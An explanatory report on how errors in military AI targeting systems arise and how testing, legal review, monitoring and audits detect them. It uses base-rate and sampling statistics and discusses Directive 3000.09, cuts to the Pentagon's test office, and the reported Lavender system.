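# Detecting, assessing and correcting errors in military AI, and the role of audits

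## What counts as an error in a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for many tasks, including logistics, surveillance, cyber operations and the control of weapons. Its most contested use is targeting, which means finding people and objects that a force might attack, choosing among them and sometimes carrying out the attack. Armed forces use two kinds of AI system for targeting. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or checks targets for people who decide whether to attack.

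An error in a military AI system is an output or action that departs from what the system's makers and users intended, or from what the law allows, whether it comes from the data, the model, the operator or the procedure. A false positive, in which the system wrongly labels a person or object as a target, can lead to the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. A false negative, in which it misses a real target or threat, can leave a ship or city undefended. Engineers can often reduce one only by accepting more of the other, because a more sensitive detector misses fewer targets and threats but wrongly labels more people and objects.

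### Two kinds of system

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes how an autonomous weapon works. Once a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure, for example, heat, movement, shape or radar signals. It strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the infrared signature of a certain military vehicle. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such weapons do not require AI. They include mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike) and the close-in guns that defend ships from missiles. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used them against missiles, radars and warships, away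 from civilians and under a supervisor who can step in, but the ICRC sees those limits loosening.

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, and the choice of definition affects which incidents count as errors by one. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The British definition of 2018 covered only a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that no existing weapon meets. Negotiators at the United Nations have since moved towards a more practical test. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Agreement on this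 definition is provisional, and the group revised the draft in June 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

The meaning of "lethal" is also unsettled. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* explains that the chair's draft applies the word to any weapon with the capacity to kill a person. Taddeo and Blanchard instead call a weapon lethal if its users deploy it to apply lethal force. A system meant only to destroy equipment could therefore be lethal under the first definition but not the second.

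Decision-support systems are a more loosely defined category. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts their functions into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (forecasting enemy movements, for instance) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). Habsora, or "Gospel", a reported Israeli system, recommends targets from pooled intelligence, while people formally authorise the strikes. Another reported Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a target they have already chosen reaches a given place. The ICRC accepted in a submission to the UN Secretary-General that decision-support systems may help to reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use them properly.

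In principle, a false positive in an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack, whereas in a decision-support system it does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. In practice, the two kinds of system overlap. The Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that the same target-recognition software can steer a weapon or supply information to an analyst. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. An operator who approves every recommendation without thought has turned an advisory tool into something close to an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon or as decision support should depend on how a force configures and uses it, and not only on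 what the force bought.

### From sensor data to a strike

Military doctrines differ in detail, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several published ones into a targeting cycle of four phases:

1. Commanders set the goals of the campaign. AI has little direct part in this so far, although software for wargames may influence the choice of goals.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and choose the means of attack. Here decision-support systems do much of their work. One technique flags a person as a possible target because his or her daily movements resemble those of existing suspects. Other tools suggest a munition, or could improve estimates of the damage to civilians nearby.
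3. Forces find the target and attack it. Autonomous weapons operate only in this phase, while decision-support systems help people to track a target and keep its location current.
4. Staff assess what the attack achieved. Software can help to judge the damage and to draft reports.

The phases overlap and loop back, so an error in one phase can spread to others. A wrong entry on a target list in phase 2 may look like an established fact by the time it reaches an aircrew in phase 3, and a poor damage assessment in phase 4 can leave the mistake undiscovered.

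A single engagement involves a shorter chain of steps. A sensor takes a measurement, and software compares it with a target profile or with patterns learned from earlier examples, then assigns a label, sometimes with a score for how good the match is. In an autonomous weapon, a match triggers the strike, while in a decision-support system, the label appears on a screen and a person has to weigh it against other intelligence, consider the law and decide whether to approve the strike.

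The ICRC identifies four aspects of an autonomous weapon's performance that matter: whether the target profile describes only lawful targets, whether the sensor detects what the profile requires, whether the software and trigger work reliably, and whether the munition hits what the system selected. A weapon can do well on the last three and still strike the wrong target if someone wrote a profile that also matches things that are not lawful targets.

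### Where errors come from

Most of what can go wrong along this chain comes from one of six sources. The examples in the table are hypothetical, and the one about trucks comes from the ICRC.

| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Stale or wrong input data | A database still lists a building as a barracks after the soldiers have left and families have moved in. |
| Misclassification | A weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over strikes similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. |
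| Use outside the domain of use | A force trains and tests a vehicle detector in open desert, then runs it in a crowded city. |
| Operator over-trust | An analyst approves a proposed target without opening the intelligence behind it. |
| Enemy deception | The enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals, and a drone miscalculates its own position. |
| Interaction between systems | One program passes on a rough location, and the next treats it as exact. |

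Stale data may be among the most dangerous errors, because even a model that works perfectly will give a wrong answer if its data no longer matches the world. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Data that was correct when a weapon went into action can also become outdated. A soldier can surrender or fall wounded within seconds, and a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned is a military target only while the army uses it. The ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon could reliably tell a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it, because the two movements may look alike to a sensor.

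A system's domain of use is the set of conditions (places, targets, weather, enemy behaviour) for which a force has tested and approved it. AI systems tend to fail outside the tasks and environments they were designed for, often with no visible sign. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, therefore recommended that every military AI system have "an explicit, well-defined domain of use". Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, quote this principle with approval and add that forces should monitor a system throughout its deployment, since even slight changes to its inputs can disproportionately degrade its performance.

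Automation bias is the tendency to put more confidence in an automated system's output than in one's own critical judgement. Speed makes it worse, because if software produces targets faster than staff can examine them, checking becomes a formality and more attacks take place before better information arrives. The system's design can also contribute, so not every such case is simply a human failing. Blanchard and Bruun point out that developers build these tools to simplify the picture of the battlefield by filtering out clutter, so an operator may miss civilians because the designers chose not to display them.

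Military AI differs from most civilian software because opponents have strong reasons to jam it, feed it false signals or corrupt its training data, and because weapons from both sides interact in combinations that nobody could test in advance. For these reasons, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. It also warns that large swarms may behave in ways that nobody can infer from a single unit's behaviour.

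These sources of error usually occur together. An old photograph may lead to a wrong label, which a hurried analyst then accepts. An investigator who identifies only the analyst's mistake has found one of three causes, and correcting only that mistake leaves the old photograph in the database.

### The rules that apply

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for the conduct of war, determines whether a targeting error is also a legal wrong. Its main text on attacks is the first *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The ICRC regards the core rules as customary law, which also binds states that never joined the treaty. Three of these rules matter most for targeting.

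- Distinction. Attackers must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection when they surrender or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. In case of doubt, the Protocol establishes a presumption of civilian status.
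- Proportionality. Even against a lawful target, nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

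The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that these rules apply whether or not AI is used. States agree on this, but ThePrint reported in March 2026 that there were still almost no binding international standards specific to autonomous weapons, and that Russia and the United States were among those that consider existing law sufficient.

In the ICRC's view, the legal duty to comply falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself. Before activating an autonomous weapon, a commander must therefore judge whether every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful. The law is less developed on how far a person may rely on a decision-support system when judging whether a strike is lawful.

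The legality of an attack also depends on what the attacker could have known or expected beforehand. Proportionality is judged by the harm the attacker could expect, and precautions by the information reasonably available at the time. A strike that kills civilians by mistake is therefore not automatically unlawful. Nor does a reckless strike become lawful because no civilians were present.

### Errors, unwanted outcomes and lawful harm

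An unwanted outcome is harm that nobody intended, including harm from a system that worked as specified. Suppose an autonomous weapon is searching for one type of enemy radar vehicle. If it hits a civilian lorry with a similar outline, that false positive is an error. If it hits the right vehicle and a fragment kills a farmer whom no feasible check would have revealed, the death is an unwanted outcome that involved no error. If the strike kills a family that the commander knew lived nearby, the law permits those deaths as incidental harm, provided the commander took the feasible precautions and reasonably judged that the expected harm was not excessive.

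Taddeo and colleagues note that just war theory, the ethical tradition behind much of this law, tolerates harm to non-combatants that attackers foresee but do not intend. But its strict limits of proportionality, necessity and due care leave very few permitted cases.

The harder cases are those in which specification and law diverge, and an inquiry that uses only one of these standards will miss some errors. If the designers of the weapon that strikes utility trucks specified its targets as "trucks of this shape", a strike on a truck full of refugees would pass a test against the specification. Under the principle of distinction, the same strike is an error, and its source is the target profile. A defensive system that does not detect an incoming missile, by contrast, has failed at its task without breaking any rule of war.

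### Identifying, assessing, remedying

In a separate 2022 article on moral responsibility for autonomous weapons, Taddeo and Blanchard recommended that armed forces set up a three-step process for responding to errors: find the "mistakes and unwanted outcomes", work out the impact and cost of each, and decide what redress and remedy should follow. This wording covers harm from systems that worked as specified as well as outright mistakes. Another of their eight recommendations was ethics-based auditing, a structured check of whether a system and the organisation using it follow stated ethical principles. These audits would cover how a force acquires and deploys its weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

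Taddeo and colleagues had already called for ethical auditing of the entire decision-making process, including the people involved, as well as redress and clear rules on who is accountable for an AI system's mistakes. Their principles covered support functions and cyber operations, and they left the use of physical force for later work.

Among weapons, the 2022 recommendations cover only non-lethal ones, meaning those whose users do not intend to kill or permanently injure people. They are meant to support individuals who willingly accept responsibility in advance for effects they cannot foresee. Taddeo and Blanchard hold that nobody may take such a gamble with other people's lives, so they reject lethal autonomous weapons. Applying their three steps to lethal weapons, or to software that advises human targeters, goes further than they did. The steps can be applied there easily enough, since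 a force can investigate a wrongful strike whatever it thinks of the weapon. But the proposal is brief, and it leaves open who should run the process, how they would learn of a mistake and what would oblige an armed force to act on the findings.

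## How are errors found before a system is fielded?

Before a military fields a system (puts it into operational use), developers, military testers and lawyers can look for errors when a wrong label does not yet harm anyone. They use six main methods, which overlap.

| Method | What people do | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Engineers compare the system with its written specification. | Coding faults; a detector that misses its required accuracy |
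| Validation | Engineers and users check that a system built to specification does the job they need. | A faulty specification, such as a target profile that also fits civilian vehicles |
| Developmental testing | Developers try out parts and prototypes under controlled conditions, while the design can still change. | Misclassification; sensors that fail in dust, heat or darkness |
| Operational testing | Ordinary troops use the whole system in realistic conditions, against a mock enemy. | Operator over-trust; confusing displays; faults that appear only when systems work together |
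| Red-teaming | A team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. | Weakness to decoys, jamming, false signals and corrupted data |
| Legal review | Lawyers judge whether the weapon's expected use would break the law. | A weapon that is unlawful, or lawful only within limits that its designers did not set |

Verification cannot catch an error in the specification itself. If the specified target profile is "trucks of this shape", testers have to ask during validation whether that shape is a good enough sign of a military truck.

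Verification is also harder for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer can read the rule a conventional program uses to sort vehicles. A model trained on examples has no such written rule, only a very large set of numerical weights, so engineers mostly have to run it on test images and count the mistakes. The result depends heavily on which images they choose.

Operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon is useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specification, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO. For a decision-support system, this means testing the software and its users together, because scoring the software's labels on stored images cannot show whether a tired analyst would notice the wrong ones. Testers could plant known errors among the recommendations, run the exercise at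 wartime speed and count how many of the errors the staff approve.

Most testing measures how a system performs on average, whereas a red team looks for the worst case. If the team finds a pattern of netting that makes a detector label a bus as a missile launcher, it has shown that the weakness exists but not how often the system would make that mistake by chance. Finding nothing is reassuring only if the team had as much skill, time and access as a real enemy would.

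The timing of tests matters too, because a flaw found late is expensive to fix. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's test policies for weapons in general. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommended involving testers from the start of planning, testing in repeated rounds, using digital replicas of the weapon and asking future users for their views throughout. The Pentagon accepted seven of the GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Members of Congress wrote in a letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026) in August, that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of them.

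### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires states parties to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the Protocol but requires similar reviews as a matter of policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires a legal review whenever a service intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The most sensitive autonomous weapons need a preliminary review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

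Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. Whether a rifle is indiscriminate is fairly plain from its design, but for a weapon that picks its own targets, the answer depends on how often and where it picks wrongly, so the lawyers need the testers' data. A rate of false positives that is tolerable on the open sea, where there are few civilian ships, may be unacceptable in a city. A useful review of such a weapon will often end in a list of conditions, which become part of the weapon's domain of use.

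A review of this kind has several limits:

- It covers the weapon's normal expected use and cannot settle whether a particular strike is proportionate, since that depends on who is nearby at the time.
- If engineers retrain the model afterwards, the reviewers' conclusion rests on test data from a system that no longer exists.
- Article 36 applies to weapons, means and methods of warfare, and lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is any of these. A state that thinks it is not may field such software without a review.
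- The article prescribes no procedure and does not oblige a state to publish its findings, so outsiders can rarely judge a review's quality, although a national audit office might at least check that it took place.

### Why an accurate detector can still be wrong half the time

Suppose a module labels the vehicles in drone footage as military or civilian. The area has 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. The module detects 95% of the military vehicles and mislabels 1% of the civilian ones as military.

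| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All vehicles | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

Of the 194 alarms, 99 are false, or about 51%. The module is rarely wrong about any given civilian vehicle, but there are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one, so even a small error rate yields as many false alarms as true ones. In general, if a share *m* of vehicles is military, the module detects a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are correct is

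*md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

This module labels 9,896 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. But a module that never flagged anything would label slightly more correctly (9,900).

The share of alarms that are correct depends as much on the mix of vehicles as on the module. Testers often use roughly equal numbers of each class, because there would otherwise be too few military vehicles to measure how well the module detects them. With 5,000 of each, the same module would raise 4,750 true alarms and 50 false ones, and a reader of the test report might expect 99 alarms in 100 to be right. In an area with 10 military vehicles among 10,000, about nine alarms in ten would be wrong. A test report therefore needs to give the two error rates separately, along with the mix of vehicles that the force expects to meet.

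In the original example, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%, without missing more military vehicles, for only one alarm in ten to be false. The rate can also rise when conditions change. If it doubled to 2% in an unfamiliar city, two alarms in three would be false.

If the module is part of a decision-support system, an analyst receives a list of 194 entries that all have the same label and has to find the 99 that are wrong.

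### How much a clean test record proves

Testers sometimes report that a system went through all its trials without a failure. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. Suppose the system fails in a share *p* of its uses and the trials are independent. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

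(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 1%. A system that fails once in 100 uses would still complete 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failure-free trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but testers cannot establish that from the trials alone.

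No military will fire 30,000 missiles to test one design. Software that labels stored images can be tested that many times cheaply, and so can a weapon in a simulator, though simulated trials can only put an upper limit on the weapon's failure rate in the simulator. Engineers can also use their knowledge of how a system works internally. For example, they may be able to prove that a piece of conventional code will always block any attack outside a set area, which no number of trials could establish. They can rarely prove anything as strong about a trained model's ability to recognise a truck.

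The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred passes over the same few parked trucks on one afternoon are closer to a handful of independent trials than to 300. Now suppose the 300 trials were independent but all took place in the desert, and the force later uses the system in a city one time in ten. If the system fails in one out of five city uses, its overall failure rate is at least 2%, twice the limit the desert trials seemed to establish.

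An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. Once enemy soldiers find a pattern of netting that fools the detector, they can cause that failure whenever they like, even if it rarely occurred in testing. They might do so to hide their own vehicles or to make the weapon hit the wrong people. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly-fire or civilian-harm incidents, because such an incident could lead a host country to restrict American use of its bases or airspace. The rule of three doesn't account for deliberately caused failures, because it describes failures that happen by chance.

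Software updates create a similar problem. Strictly speaking, 300 clean trials of one version are evidence about that version only. A force that updates a model every month must either repeat the trials each time or have good reason to believe the update did not change the tested behaviour.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, and its stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It defines failure broadly, to include human error, confusing interfaces, jamming and decoys as well as malfunctions. Its main demands on testing are these:

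- Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational testing, whichever purchasing route it takes. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures, and that it stays within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input.
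- For weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system with new data.
- After the first round of operational testing, any further change must go through appropriate testing to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. If the change gives the weapon a new mode of operation, testers must examine how it behaves in that mode, and some changes may require a new operational test of the whole system.
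- The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, and substantial changes need new approval. The directive exempts several groups of weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for any weapon. The waiver clause contains no exemption from the testing rules, so the tests remain compulsory. However, the three officials would not have to confirm the results before troops received the weapon.

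The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds are set. It gives no figure for how reliable a weapon must be. Leaving room for judgement is reasonable because weapons differ so much, but an outsider cannot tell from the text whether 300 trials without a failure would be enough, or 30,000.

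The directive only partly covers decision-support systems. It applies to functions inside a weapon system that track, flag or prioritise targets for an operator, but it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so free-standing software that draws up target lists appears to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to command software that can select and engage targets without further human action. Even that definition might not cover software whose recommendations a person must approve.

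A newer version of the directive may have replaced the requirements described here. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the most recent. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS welcomed the regular revisions because AI changes quickly. Gallego feared that a rushed update would shorten testing, and pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". When the deadline arrived in early September, the Washington Examiner commentary *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the update as pending.

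Projects may also fail to follow written requirements. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026) covered another GAO audit, in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The armed services test their own weapons, which gives them an interest in good results. Congress therefore created an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983. It did so after scandals that included rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The office's director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees the standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, evaluates whether the systems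 it oversees have met them, and decides which later changes need more tests.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilian posts. It had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Other sources give lower starting figures. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the whole staff at 94, and the unit-by-unit table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 civilian posts. The GAO table also shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026. The land warfare unit fell from 19 posts to 4 and then rose to 5, while the cyber unit fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9.

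The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cuts do not explain every removal, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

In his memo, Hegseth described some of the office's work as redundant, non-essential and not required by law, and projected savings of $300 million a year. He gave a broader reason in a speech that November, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument for this is that slow testing can also endanger troops, by making them wait longer for better weapons. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's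 testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Others, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, agreed that it could speed up fielding but feared the loss of independent oversight.

The GAO found in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff said they had to cover more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Two losses bear directly on AI. The office was left with little expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and false signals that can mislead a weapon's sensors,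 and the reorganisation abolished the directorate for emerging technologies.

Staff also worried that the services might avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route. Directive 3000.09 still requires testing for any autonomous weapons among the other programmes, but the services can do this testing without the independent office evaluating the results.

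Military Times pointed out that the GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. This is limited reassurance, because an office with fewer specialists is less likely to find and document such a case. Outsiders also have less information than before. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to members of Congress in a letter published by Senator Warren's office. They asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and share the analysis behind the staff cuts, which they said it had never provided.

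Congress may give the office more to do. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June that would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. The bill would require the office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. In the same year, the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

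## How are errors found once a system is in use?

Testing before fielding misses some errors, and new ones arise in war as the enemy adapts and data goes out of date. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), which grew out of work for a US national commission, therefore treats monitoring as part of fielding a system. A force can keep logs, set alarms for unfamiliar inputs, track changes in performance and re-check a random sample of outputs. It can also let operators challenge the system, assess the damage after each strike, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and listen to outsiders. Most of these methods are limited because the force often never learns what it hit.

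### Why the truth about a target often stays unknown

To count a system's errors, someone has to compare its outputs with what was really there. A weather service can do this every day because it soon learns whether it rained. It can be harder after an air strike, when the vehicle that was hit may be a burnt wreck behind enemy lines and everyone in it dead. If the force records only that it destroyed the target, a strike on a bus that the software mistook for a missile launcher counts as a success.

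Suppose a force strikes 100 vehicles, 10 of them civilian. If it discovers only two of those ten mistakes, its records show an error rate of 2% when the real rate is 10%. If engineers then use the strike records to train the next version of the model, they will train it to classify vehicles like the other eight as military.

False negatives stay hidden because staff rarely examine the people and vehicles that the software did not flag. They may discover a missed launcher only when it fires. Cases in which an analyst rejected a proposed target are often the easiest to settle, because the person or vehicle is still there to investigate, but a busy force has little immediate reason to spend time on them.

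### Logs, alarms and changes in performance

An audit trail is built from logs, which are useful only if the force decided beforehand what to record. For a decision-support system, the log should include the input data and its date, the model version, the label and score, what the operator saw, the decision and the time it took. A supervisor can use such a log to detect some failures even without knowing what the targets actually were. If analysts approved 998 of 1,000 proposals after about 15 seconds each, for example, the supervisor has good reason to suspect that the review was a formality. However, nobody can tell from the entry "military truck, 0.93" alone whether the object was a military truck. A loitering munition destroys its on-board records when it explodes, so it has to transmit them first, which jamming may prevent.

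An alarm for unfamiliar inputs measures how far a new image or record lies from the examples used in training. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the system warns the operator or gives no label. Engineers need a good record of the training data, and they must set the limit carefully, because operators soon ignore an alarm that goes off too often. The alarm on a detector trained in the desert might go off in a snowy city, but it would probably not go off for a civilian lorry of the same model as the army's. Outdated intelligence, the reported cause of the Minab school strike, does not look unusual either.

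In a chapter on moral responsibility in human-AI teams, Kate Devitt of the University of Queensland recalls a medical case that shows the same weakness. Developers trained a Covid model on scans of patients who were standing up or lying down. The patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model wrongly learned to predict risk from posture. A scan of someone lying down was a familiar input, so it would not have triggered this kind of alarm.

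Tracking changes in performance means comparing this week's figures with earlier ones. Where staff do not know the true error rate, they have to follow substitutes, such as the share of objects flagged or the share of proposals that analysts reject. These figures are hard to interpret. Take the module from the previous section, which raised 194 alarms among 10,000 vehicles, 99 of them false. Two quite different changes would push the total up by about half:

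| What changed | True alarms | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| The enemy brought in another 100 military vehicles, replacing 100 civilian ones | 190 | 98 | 288 |
| The false-positive rate doubled from 1% to 2% | 95 | 198 | 293 |

A monitor that counts alarms would show nearly the same rise in both cases, although the second change doubles the danger to civilians. When the count rises, someone still has to find out what the flagged vehicles are.

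The war itself can also cause the change. In Gaza, bombing destroyed or damaged most homes and displaced almost the whole population. Israeli intelligence sources said this impaired the army's databases and the software that linked people to houses, according to a +972 Magazine investigation republished by Transcend.

### Random re-checking and the Lavender case

Random re-checking comes closest to measuring the error rate directly. Reviewers draw a random sample of the system's outputs and determine, as well as they can, whether each one was correct. They should work from sources that the system did not use, and preferably without seeing its score. This method often misses rare errors. In the example above, the module missed 5 military vehicles among the 9,806 vehicles it did not flag, so a random sample of 300 unflagged vehicles would usually include none of the 5.

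One of the few public accounts of such a check in wartime concerns Lavender, a reported Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

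The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reported the same figures, but from the same six testimonies, which Abraham had shared with the newspaper. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a presentation and a book by senior officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, that describe tools very similar to Lavender. This makes the general account more credible but does not confirm the error rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes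 that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the Israeli military opens its systems to inspection. The 10% figure therefore rests on anonymous insiders' descriptions of an internal check whose exact sample size is unknown.

The sources also disagree about timing. One source, in the text Transcend republished, said the mass bombing of junior suspects took place only in the first week or two of the war. If so, much of the bombing came before the check that supposedly justified it.

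The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a published reply to the Guardian. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions, and require commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The reply gives no error rate, and it describes what the rules require rather than what the officers said they did.

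#### What a 10% error rate would mean

Even if the figure is accurate, a sample gives only an estimate. If reviewers find a share *p* of errors in a random sample of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 300, this comes to 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The true rate would then probably lie between 6.6% and 13.4%, which on a list of 37,000 names means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked. "Several hundred" could also mean a smaller or larger sample:

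| Sample size | Margin (points) | Likely error rate | Wrong names among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.2 | 5.8–14.2% | about 2,200–5,200 |
| 300 | 3.4 | 6.6–13.4% | about 2,400–5,000 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 7.4–12.6% | about 2,700–4,700 |
| 900 | 2.0 | 8.0–12.0% | about 3,000–4,400 |

These figures are for names on a list, not people killed, and the sources did not say how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

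The margin of error accounts only for chance in which names were sampled, and other problems could matter more. One is that the list kept changing. According to Abraham, officers lowered the threshold on days when they were short of targets, and Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers when officers used a broader definition of a Hamas operative. An error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one, which adds names that the system rated as less likely to be operatives.

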